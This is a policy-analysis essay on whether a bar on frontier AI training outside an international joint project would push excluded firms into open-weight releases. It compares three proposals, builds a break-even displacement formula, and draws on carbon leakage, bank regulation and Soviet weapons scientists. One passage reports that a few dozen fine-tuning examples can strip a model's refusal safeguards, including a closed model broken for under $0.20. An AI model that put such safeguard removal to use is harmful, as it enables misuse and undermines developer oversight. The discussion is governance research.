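# Would barring firms from frontier AI training push their effort into open-weight releases?

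## The bar on frontier training and the displacement argument

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would give one international project the sole right to train the most advanced models. They aim to lower frontier risk, meaning harm from the most advanced systems themselves, including the loss of human control over them. The displacement argument is an objection to such a rule. Companies shut out of frontier training would still have their researchers, money and chips, and according to the argument, they would use these to make open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Misuse risk, the harm people do when they use a model for attacks, fraud or weapons, would then rise as frontier risk fell.

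### Frontier training, open weights and joint projects

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of data and adjust the weights little by little to improve its output. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of the later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many.

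Frontier training means training runs at or near the largest scale yet attempted, which produce the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run of known size, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Belfield expects frontier training to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, start-up or open-source group can afford, so rules on it concern perhaps five to ten companies.

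Such rules usually rest on a training cap, an amount of FLOP above which a run is illegal or needs permission. A limit on dangerous abilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield notes, whereas an inspector can count computation in advance.

After training a model, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt. An open-weight model need not be fully open-source software, since its developer may keep the training data and code private.

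A company that sells access to a model can refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, because copies then run on machines it does not control. CFG's *Beyond the binary* says such models "cannot be contained" after release. A determined user can also remove the developer's safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. Closed models can be vulnerable too. Qi and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Gomes also describes, broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through a service that OpenAI sold for adapting it. OpenAI could still withdraw that service, an option a developer does not have once others hold the weights.

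The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

A joint project is an AI development effort run by several governments, with the sole right to do frontier training. The bar is the rule that forbids such training outside the project. An excluded firm is a company that the bar stops from frontier training and that the joint project does not absorb. The number of excluded firms would depend on the project's design. Belfield, for instance, sketches a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would begin with a pilot, grow as it produced results, and later absorb the remaining projects.

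### What three proposals forbid and what they leave legal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the plainest version of the bar in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means systems that match or outdo people at most valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud computing companies to block any outside training run above a cap, and would later track advanced chips and control their export. A footnote suggests a cap of 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. The cap would fall over time, since better algorithms let smaller runs reach the same ability. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), argues that pairing a monopoly with a global cap would let researchers study how to control powerful systems without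 having to race anyone.

MAGIC would allow all training under the compute cap. Hausenloy and colleagues say work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, could continue. But the cap is based on the number of operations, regardless of purpose, so a company could also train a general-purpose chatbot with 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", described in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is looser. It is named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran early communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. MacAskill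 wants at least a short monopoly so that the developer has room to slow down and can guard the weights more easily. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

In his summary, MacAskill describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty text is milder. Members could train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and overseers could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. States outside the project would lose AI-related trade if they passed the same limit without permission. The draft sets no conditions on training below 10^27 FLOP. MacAskill presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

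*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the three texts. Drafted on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, it would stop everyone from training at the frontier. It does not set up a joint project, and lists a shared, monitored one only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. It is a useful comparison because it shows how much a bar could cover.

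The MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 in writing and confirm that it used only listed techniques. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The draft would also restrict research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Companies could keep running existing models, and work on particular applications, such as medicine or self-driving cars, would remain legal, in some cases even above the cap.

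The table places the caps beside models of known or estimated size, with figures from Belfield, Epoch AI, and Scher and colleagues.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Model or limit |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 | GPT-2 (open-weight, OpenAI) |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring begins |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ceiling on further training of older models |
| 10^24 | MAGIC and MIRI draft: cap |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight, China) |
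| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (open-weight, OpenAI) |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Intelsat for AGI: cap |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have made DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B illegal to train, though not the much smaller GPT-2. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed every model in the table. The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, or a little over four years of frontier progress if training compute grows fivefold a year. The lower cap would take away the main activity of every leading AI company, while the higher one would restrict only the runs that come after Grok 4 and let a company keep most of its present work.

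### The argument in five links

The displacement argument is a chain of five claims.

1. The bar frees resources. Researchers, money and chips that an excluded firm would have used for frontier training become available for something else.
2. The firm uses them to build other models, below the cap, and does not move them into ordinary software, rent out the chips or return the money to its investors.
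3. The firm publishes the weights of those models, although it could sell access to them.
4. The published models are more capable than the open-weight models that would have appeared without the bar, or they reach the same capability sooner.
5. The added misuse does more harm than the bar prevents at the frontier.

The conclusion depends on all five. The argument fails for a firm that trains smaller models and keeps them closed, and for one that publishes models no better than those already in circulation. Even where excluded firms publish better models, the bar may be worth having if the frontier risk it removes is large enough.

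Displacement is activity that a restriction moves elsewhere instead of ending. The displacement rate is the share of freed resources that goes into open-weight work that would not have happened without the bar. If a bar frees $10 billion at one company, and the company spends $1 billion of it on open-weight models it would not otherwise have built, the rate is 10 percent. If the company had already planned to spend that $1 billion on open-weight models, the rate is zero.

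The claim about capability is hard to judge because a bar could both slow and speed up progress in open-weight models. Their developers now learn from frontier work by reading published methods and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This frontier spillover would shrink if the joint project kept its models and methods secret. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if training were capped below the amount of computation in common use. More talent and money below the cap could speed up those improvements, which is why the displacement argument has force.

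### A published relative of the argument

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the closely related argument that limiting access to AI models may move risk elsewhere without reducing it, unless people have a supervised alternative. Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels that nobody oversees or to providers outside Western regulation, and countries without large data centres to become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

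Most of the evidence concerns users and buyers. In a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both cases show people getting round a limit rather than a developer changing what it makes. Gomes's closest example of a developer doing that is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025 despite American export controls on chips. The release is good evidence that a company with restricted hardware can publish a strong model, but weak evidence that the restriction led the company to publish it.

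The two arguments therefore have a similar structure, but Gomes writes about limits on access to models, while the bar is a limit on training them. Gomes mainly describes how users respond, whereas the displacement argument is about developers. Gomes also values open weights as a way for poorer countries to get AI, while the displacement argument treats additional releases as a drawback.

Gomes's claim is also conditional. Gomes grants that licensing, export controls and limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for models with extreme capabilities, but says displacement may offset the gain where no governed alternative exists. Intelsat for AGI would supply such an alternative for users, since countries that kept to the cap would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models. That might reduce demand for unsupervised models, but it would not put an excluded firm's engineers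 and chips to other use.

### Whether the proposals answer it

Hausenloy and colleagues write that they do not mean to dismiss the misuse risks of models below the cap, but that these models "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones" and that human oversight and evaluation can largely control them. This reasoning fits published weights poorly, because whoever downloads a model also supervises it, and in a case of misuse that person is the attacker. The description is also dated, since by 2025 Scher and colleagues could point to the growing ability of AI systems to complete long software tasks, and better algorithms bring such abilities within reach of smaller training runs. The MAGIC paper includes a promise of "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", which could cover publication, but it contains no rule to enforce this. That leaves the plan to lower the cap, which would limit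 how capable a published model could become.

MacAskill discusses publication only for the project's own models. Releasing their weights would need a two-thirds majority of votes. The draft treaty also requires that nobody could realistically alter the project's models into unsafe ones. A published model would probably fail this test because users can cheaply strip its safeguards. Neither provision applies to a company that trains a model with less than 10^27 FLOP and posts the weights. The scheme does weaken the first step of the displacement argument, because companies that work for the project are not excluded and such a high cap frees fewer resources.

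The MIRI draft goes furthest. Its cap limits the size of new models, its research restrictions target the algorithmic gains that would otherwise make small models more capable, and its monitored facilities leave excluded firms little freedom in how they use large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with published weights, and concede that no agreement could stop people from using the published ones. They think it feasible to prevent large modifications, so the draft caps further training at 10^23 FLOP. But removing safeguards is a small modification that takes only a few dozen examples and far less computation than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would begin.

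None of the draft's fifteen articles settles whether the developer of a permitted model may publish its weights. In an appendix on steps governments could take before any agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models relevant to biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

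## How much displacement would make the bar harmful on balance

The bar would be harmful on balance if the misuse it adds exceeds the harm it prevents, or d × R × m > F + S. Here R is the amount of resources the bar frees, in money or any other unit, and d is the displacement rate, the share of those resources that moves to open-weight work. Each unit of this extra work adds misuse harm m. F is the frontier harm the bar averts, and S is the misuse it averts because open-weight developers lose frontier spillover.

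Change in expected harm = d × R × m − F − S

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. All the terms must cover the same period and use the same unit. A positive result means that the bar does more harm than good. Setting the result to zero and solving for d gives the break-even rate, the displacement rate above which the bar is harmful on balance:

d* = (F + S) / (R × m)

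### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose R = 100, m = 0.02, F = 1 and S = 0.2. If all the freed resources went into new open-weight work, misuse harm would rise by 100 × 0.02 = 2. The bar averts F + S = 1.2, so the break-even rate is 1.2 / 2, or 60 percent. If the bar achieves less, with F = 0.3 and S = 0.1, while R and m stay the same, the break-even rate falls to 0.4 / 2, or 20 percent. The table gives the change in expected harm at three displacement rates, again with invented numbers.

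| Displacement rate | F = 1, S = 0.2 | F = 0.3, S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 40% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 80% | +0.4 | +1.2 |

The break-even rate can exceed 100 percent. With F = 3 and S = 0.2, it would be 160 percent, so the bar would reduce harm even if every freed researcher and chip went into open-weight models.

F could also be negative. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause in AI development would make catastrophe more likely. Its reasons include that researchers could test safety ideas only on weaker models and that one or a few AIs would be more likely to suddenly gain immense power. If a joint project had similar effects, and they outweighed its benefits, the bar could do harm without any displacement. The essay also predicts that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Secret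 frontier training of this kind lowers F but does not raise d, because d covers only open-weight work.

The formula leaves out the benefits of publishing weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds: outside scrutiny of models, easier research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. Let b be the benefit per unit of displaced work, so that m − b replaces m. If b were 0.01 in the examples above, both break-even rates would double, to 120 and 40 percent. If b were larger than m, displacement would count in the bar's favour. A full account would also subtract what people lose when excluded firms stop making frontier products.

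### The same sum in climate economics

Economists have formal models of a similar problem called carbon leakage. When one country restricts emissions, production may grow in another and raise emissions there. The leakage rate is the increase elsewhere divided by the cut at home. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2021) models a country that acts alone inside a larger carbon-pricing system. In this model, the change in total emissions equals the cut at home multiplied by (1 − L) and by (1 − W), where L is the leakage rate and W is the "waterbed effect". The waterbed effect arises when emission permits are limited and other firms use the ones the country no longer needs. A training cap limits the size of each run but not the total across all runs, so W has no counterpart here and the result depends on the leakage rate.

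Perino and colleagues split that rate into two factors. Output leakage is the share of lost production that rivals replace, and relative dirtiness is the rivals' emissions per unit divided by the restricted firm's. In one of their examples, foreign power plants hold a fifth of the market and can expand easily, and demand responds little to price. When the home country cuts its generation, these plants replace 67 percent of the lost output. Carbon leakage is then also 67 percent if the foreign plants are equally dirty, but 133 percent if they are twice as dirty, in which case the policy raises total emissions. If the foreign plants are equally dirty but cannot expand as easily, leakage falls to 28 percent.

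The AI formula has the same structure. The frontier harm averted per unit of freed resources is F / R, or f. Leaving S aside, displacement cancels a share of the benefit equal to d × (m / f), where d corresponds to output leakage and m / f to relative dirtiness. In the example with a break-even rate of 60 percent, f is 0.01, so displaced work is twice as harmful per unit as the frontier work it replaces. Without S, the bar would break even at 50 percent displacement, and S raises that to 60 percent. A modest displacement rate can therefore cancel the whole benefit if open-weight work is much more harmful per unit than frontier work.

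S also has a parallel in carbon pricing. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes a technology channel that can make leakage negative, in which carbon prices encourage cleaner methods that spread to countries without such prices. The bar would instead reduce harm elsewhere by stopping the spread of a harmful input.

The climate models also give a reason to correct this calculation. In the account by Perino and colleagues, rival producers expand to fill a gap in the market, but d × R counts only resources that excluded firms used to employ. If customers who lost a supplier turned to existing open-weight developers, those developers could raise new money and hire new staff. If this brought in 20 units from outside, each with the same m of 0.02, misuse harm would rise by 0.4 before any freed resources moved, and the break-even rate in the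 first example would drop from 60 to 40 percent.

Prices can produce a similar effect. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, analyse two channels of carbon leakage. In the fossil fuel channel, when one region burns less fuel, the price falls and other regions burn more. In the competitiveness channel, foreign producers take market share. The two reinforce each other, so a study of either alone can understate the total. The fuel channel is weaker when fuel producers respond to a lower price by supplying less. By analogy, a bar could make AI chips cheaper for open-weight developers in its first months, while the stock of chips is fixed, and have less effect once manufacturers cut production. The rate d would then change over time. Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025), in *A Model of the Model*, identify seven economic determinants of carbon leakage, which is another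 reason not to treat d as one fixed number.

### Why harm per unit falls

Multiplying by a single m assumes that the hundredth unit of displaced work does as much harm as the first. A training cap makes this unlikely. At first, extra money and staff can bring the best open-weight model closer to the cap. Once that model reaches the cap, another team with the same budget and methods will produce a model of about the same ability, and releasing it will give an attacker little that is new.

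In an invented example, the first 20 units of displaced work add 0.04 each in misuse harm and the other 80 add 0.0025 each, so full displacement adds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. A bar that averts 1.2 is then worth having at any displacement rate, whereas with a constant m of 0.02 it broke even at 60 percent. For a bar that averts only 0.4, the break-even rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, because the most harmful work is displaced first. Falling harm per unit therefore helps the case for a bar with large benefits but can weaken the case for one with small benefits.

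How far displaced effort could raise capability depends at first on the cap. Some models with published weights already exceed MAGIC's cap, so a new model trained at that cap would add little until better methods made up for the smaller amount of computation. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is 200 times the computation used for gpt-oss-120B, so it would leave much more room for improvement. Under either cap, better algorithms and data would keep m above zero.

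### Displacement and the baseline

Measuring d requires knowing what would have happened without the bar. The same difficulty affects carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. An offset works only if the cut would not have happened without the payment. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) connects this problem with leakage and finds a "backfire effect" that appears only when the model lets relative prices change across the economy. A study that followed only the excluded firms could miss such an effect.

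Open-weight development is growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open-weight work amounts to 50 units when the bar begins and 90 units two years later. If R is 100, the increase of 40 looks like a displacement rate of 40 percent. But if the work would have reached 80 units without the bar, only 10 units are displacement and the rate is 10 percent. In the example with a break-even rate of 20 percent, the bar would then be beneficial rather than harmful. The comparison can also understate displacement. If several companies had been about to stop publishing weights, and the bar led them to continue, open-weight work might stay level even though displacement was high.

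Freed resources do not count towards d if they go back to investors or into harmless work, such as medical software. Closed models below the cap fall between harmless and open-weight work. Customers can misuse these models too, but the formula counts them as harmless because their developer can still control access.

### Leakage as a measured quantity

No government has imposed the bar, so any figure for d is a forecast. The climate literature has many forecasts of leakage and some later measurements, and the two often disagree. Chen and colleagues reviewed both. Across 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, leakage rates ranged from −8.25 to 90 percent, with a mean of about 27 percent. Wider coverage lowered the rates. One study in the review put leakage through lost competitiveness at 28 percent if the European Union acted alone and 3 percent if China joined.

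Measurements of actual trade show much less. Pooling 13 estimates from three studies, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of emissions trading on international trade. One explanation is that the European Union gave vulnerable industries free permits, which weakened the policy being studied. Recessions and energy prices also affect trade, and researchers cannot easily separate their effects from the policy's.

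For investment, by contrast, 25 estimates from four studies showed a clear shift away from regulated regions. Chinese pilot schemes had this effect within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Many models leave out this shift because they assume that capital cannot move. This evidence is more relevant than the trade evidence to the displacement argument, which is about where companies put money and staff. Two of the modelling papers in the review also found that exempting small emitters pushes resources towards unregulated firms that pollute more. A training cap also has a size exemption, though it depends on the size of the training run rather than the firm.

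The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimates carbon leakage rates for manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median is about 3 percent, but the average is 14 percent because leakage is much higher in some cases, such as basic metals and small open economies. The overall displacement rate for AI could likewise depend on the choices of one or two companies, since only five to ten are at the frontier.

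Bank regulation offers a measurement closer to d. British regulators set capital requirements for British-owned banks and foreign banks' subsidiaries, but not for foreign banks' local branches. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does Macro-Pru Leak?*, found that when the requirements rose, regulated banks lent less and the branches lent more, which offset about a third of the initial effect. Like d, this figure measures an amount of activity. A carbon leakage rate also includes relative dirtiness and corresponds to d × (m / f), so the modelling mean of 27 percent cannot serve as an estimate of d.

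Rates above 100 percent, at which a restriction defeats its own purpose, are rare but possible. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, obtained rates as high as 130 percent in a model of energy-intensive industry. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) attributes these high figures to the assumptions that unit costs fall as output grows, firms act strategically, and their products are interchangeable. It also cites other studies in which such results are considered unlikely in real conditions. The first two assumptions fit AI fairly well, since models are expensive to train but inexpensive to copy, and a few large companies watch one another closely. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) reports several cases in which leakage from a ban on mining, which also depends on large numbers of chips, raised total emissions.

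Substantial leakage does not by itself justify a weaker rule. Bengui and Bianchi (2022), in *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, model a regulator that can tax the debt of some borrowers but not others. The taxed borrowers take fewer risks, and the rest respond to the safer environment by taking more. On average, the policy's gains remain largely intact even when leakage is significant. Similarly, loosening the bar would reduce displacement but give up some of F, so the net result could be worse.

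### Different views of frontier risk

Two people who agree about displacement can still disagree about whether the bar is harmful on balance. Suppose both accept that R = 100, m = 0.02, S = 0.1 and d = 30 percent, so that displacement adds 0.6 in misuse harm. One believes the bar would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe and sets F at 5. The bar then lowers expected harm by 4.5, and the break-even rate is 255 percent, so no finding about displacement could reverse this person's judgement. The other thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely and sets F at 0.1. The bar then raises expected harm by 0.4, and the break-even rate is 10 percent. Evidence that d was 5 percent rather than 30 would change this person's mind.

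F is the harm that the bar averts, which may be much less than total frontier risk because a joint project would still train frontier models. Someone who considers those models extremely dangerous, but expects the project to handle them no better than companies do, should still choose a small F and may oppose the bar for that reason.

Views about F and m are also likely to be connected. Someone who expects the next frontier models to be capable of mass harm may expect smaller models to reach the same abilities some years later, as algorithms improve. That raises m along with F. If both double while R and S stay the same, the break-even rate hardly changes, so great concern about AI in general does not settle whether the bar is harmful on balance. The case for the bar is strongest for someone who thinks that the worst dangers come only from models above the cap and that a joint project would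 manage them better.

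## Where researchers, money and chips would go

The displacement rate depends on what researchers, investors and chip owners do once a bar takes effect, and they may make different choices. An engineer might move to the joint project while investors keep their cash and a cloud company finds another customer for the chips the engineer had used. Building an open-weight model takes staff, funding and hardware, so freeing one of them adds little if the other two are missing.

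### The researchers and their options

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) explains the range. Technical staff at frontier companies number in the thousands, while all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies number in the tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. This is consistent with an August 2026 count by the British firm Zeki Data, which found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers and interns (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). A start-up that hired 200 of them would have a large research staff but only about 1 percent of the total.

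A researcher at an excluded firm would have five main options:

- join the joint project
- build products on models that the bar permits
- join an open-weight developer, or stay with a firm that becomes one
- move to a country outside the agreement
- leave the field.

Only work on open-weight models raises the displacement rate, while frontier training abroad weakens the bar itself.

Many of these people could do product work. Even under the MIRI draft, companies would need engineers to run their existing models, secure them and adapt them for customers.

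Scher guesses that under the draft's research restrictions, criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The guess is about the banned research, not what researchers who left it would do instead.

Under a looser bar, a few skilled people could make a difference without much hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett (2025), which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the algorithmic improvements used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But other ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a researcher without a big cluster cannot tell which will work at scale.

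The number of researchers a firm has may matter less over time. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. An excluded firm could then redirect its research by giving its existing models different tasks, and the chips that run those models would matter more than its staff.

### Recruitment and non-compete clauses

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the world's best researchers with funding, reputation, cutting-edge research and computing resources that nobody else would have. They compare it with CERN, the European laboratory that has sole control of the world's largest particle collider. The offer would appeal most to people who want to work on the largest models.

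MAGIC's working conditions would put some researchers off. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and their work would be compartmentalised. Breaking a non-disclosure agreement could mean prison. MAGIC would also select staff by expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international balance, so it would turn away some willing applicants. The paper gives no headcount, but the project it describes would start with models at about GPT-4's level and move on only after showing that a safer design works. It might therefore need fewer of the engineers who now specialise in making models bigger.

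MAGIC's scientists would also sign non-compete clauses that forbid similar AI work after they leave. These clauses would help keep the project's methods away from open-weight developers, but they would not bind researchers who never joined, who are the main concern of the displacement argument. The clauses could also be hard to enforce, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, treats most non-competes as void. The project would probably need a treaty provision or federal law to override that rule.

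Under the Intelsat proposal that Forethought published, the project would hire companies, possibly including Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and their employees could work for it without changing jobs. MacAskill also argues that involving several countries would help recruit top American researchers who might be reluctant to work for a government project, and would make them more willing to accept burdensome security. But if the project hired only one company, the staff of the others would remain outside it.

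### Where people who leave frontier labs go now

Most researchers and advanced engineers who leave Google DeepMind go to another large AI developer. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

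A bar would close or shrink the frontier programmes that these people joined, so where they went is a poor guide to where researchers would go under a bar. Their reasons for moving are a better guide. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before a public listing. A well-funded open-weight developer could match the pay, but under a low training cap it could not offer work on the most capable models.

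Some researchers also care about being free to publish. By April 2025 DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers, and Zeki's analysts think that stricter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. MAGIC would be far more secretive than DeepMind, so a researcher with offers from MAGIC and an open-weight developer might choose the developer.

Some former DeepMind staff have already gone into open-weight work. Two of them, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company presented its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026, and later that month released the weights and its recipes for post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run (Deutscher 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its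 models, is also gaining staff. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, and Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries. All this happened without a bar on frontier training, so it belongs in the baseline and does not count as displacement.

New companies often lose staff to the frontier labs. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but by January 2026 several of its researchers had left, some for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In summer 2026 a co-founder announced that she was leaving, the fourth to do so within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves later AI. A lab barred from frontier training could no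 longer win people back with that kind of work, so start-ups, including open-weight ones, would find it easier to keep their researchers. Current hiring patterns may therefore understate how many researchers would end up in open-weight work. Chinese open-weight developers would probably gain less, since companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete for the same pool of talent, according to Fortune.

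### The Soviet weapons scientists

The closest precedent for a sudden release of dangerous expertise is the collapse of the Soviet Union. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states.

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested this fear by surveying more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Twenty-one percent said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing than the others.

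Half of the scientists surveyed had received Western grants. Of these, 12 percent would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of the others. (With groups of equal size, the overall share would be about 18 or 19 percent rather than 21, and the summary does not explain the difference.) Ball concluded that the grant programmes worked. But the funders had not chosen recipients at random, and scientists good enough to win a grant may also have had better prospects at home. The survey also left out the Ministry of Atomic Energy's institutes, because the ministry did not let the researchers in. Tikhonov (2001) surveyed people in five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, and the results suggested that a significant percentage of the experts there might sell their services.

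Stronger evidence on grants comes from a programme in which George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 civilian scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants needed at least three qualifying publications since 1988, and *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compares scientists just above that cutoff with similar ones just below it. For scientists near the cutoff, the grant more than doubled their publications and made them more likely to stay in science, especially outside Moscow. The individual grants seem to have discouraged emigration only in Moscow, while an additional $1,000 for the teams of the best scientists seems to have made emigration easier. Small payments could therefore keep people in their field when they had few alternatives, and the individual grants cost about $13 million in total.

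A larger programme, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), paid weapons experts to do civilian research. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set it up in 1992. Between 1994 and 2012 it spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013). That is roughly $11,600 a person. Russia later withdrew, and the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan in 2015, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

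These programmes did not always reach the right people or fully occupy them. According to a National Academies summary, a 1995 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, was generally favourable to the ISTC but warned that most funded scientists still worked for weapons institutes and might spend part of their time on weapons. In 2007, GAO found that a separate US Department of Energy programme had paid many scientists who claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

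In *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011), Sharon Weiner estimates that at least half of the American programmes' resources went to people without relevant skills. The programmes also covered only experts who still worked at their institutes. Press reports identified Vyacheslav Danilenko as the foreign expert behind technical help to Iran's nuclear programme, though he denies having helped it. He had left his institute in 1989, so he would not have qualified for the American programmes.

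Few experts seem to have acted on the willingness that the surveys recorded. In a briefing for the research organisation RAND, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argue that barriers and disincentives kept the number of actual cases low, and that a simple model of supply and demand misses this.

Many scientists chose legal alternatives. Ganguli cites Russian government estimates that between 1991 and 1993 the number of researchers fell by 31 percent in industrial science and 35 percent in higher education. Some moved to the United States, Israel or Europe, and others changed careers. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) describes how temporary fellowships abroad gradually became permanent moves.

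This record suggests that few AI researchers would move to an outlaw state to continue frontier training. They are also much richer than Soviet physicists were and have more job offers. But the record is little evidence that they would avoid open-weight work. Joining an open-weight developer is legal and respected, and often doesn't require moving house, whereas a Soviet scientist who helped Iran build a weapon risked prosecution and disgrace. The barriers that Parachini and colleagues describe would be largely absent unless the ban also covered publication. Grants would also have less effect, since the Soros payments worked in a country where $500 was a year's income.

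### What investors pay for

Investors in a frontier company pay for a share of future profits, which the company hopes to earn by selling access to models that few rivals can match. A bar would remove that prospect for the next generation of models. Investors and lenders also still hold much of the money for future training runs, and they can put it into any other industry. Researchers have specialised skills, so they cannot switch as easily. The displacement rate could therefore be much lower for money than for people.

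An excluded firm would have its own money to redirect, because it would still earn revenue from its existing models and would no longer have to pay for frontier runs. It could pass the savings to shareholders or spend them on better models below the cap, to keep customers from moving to competitors whose models were catching up.

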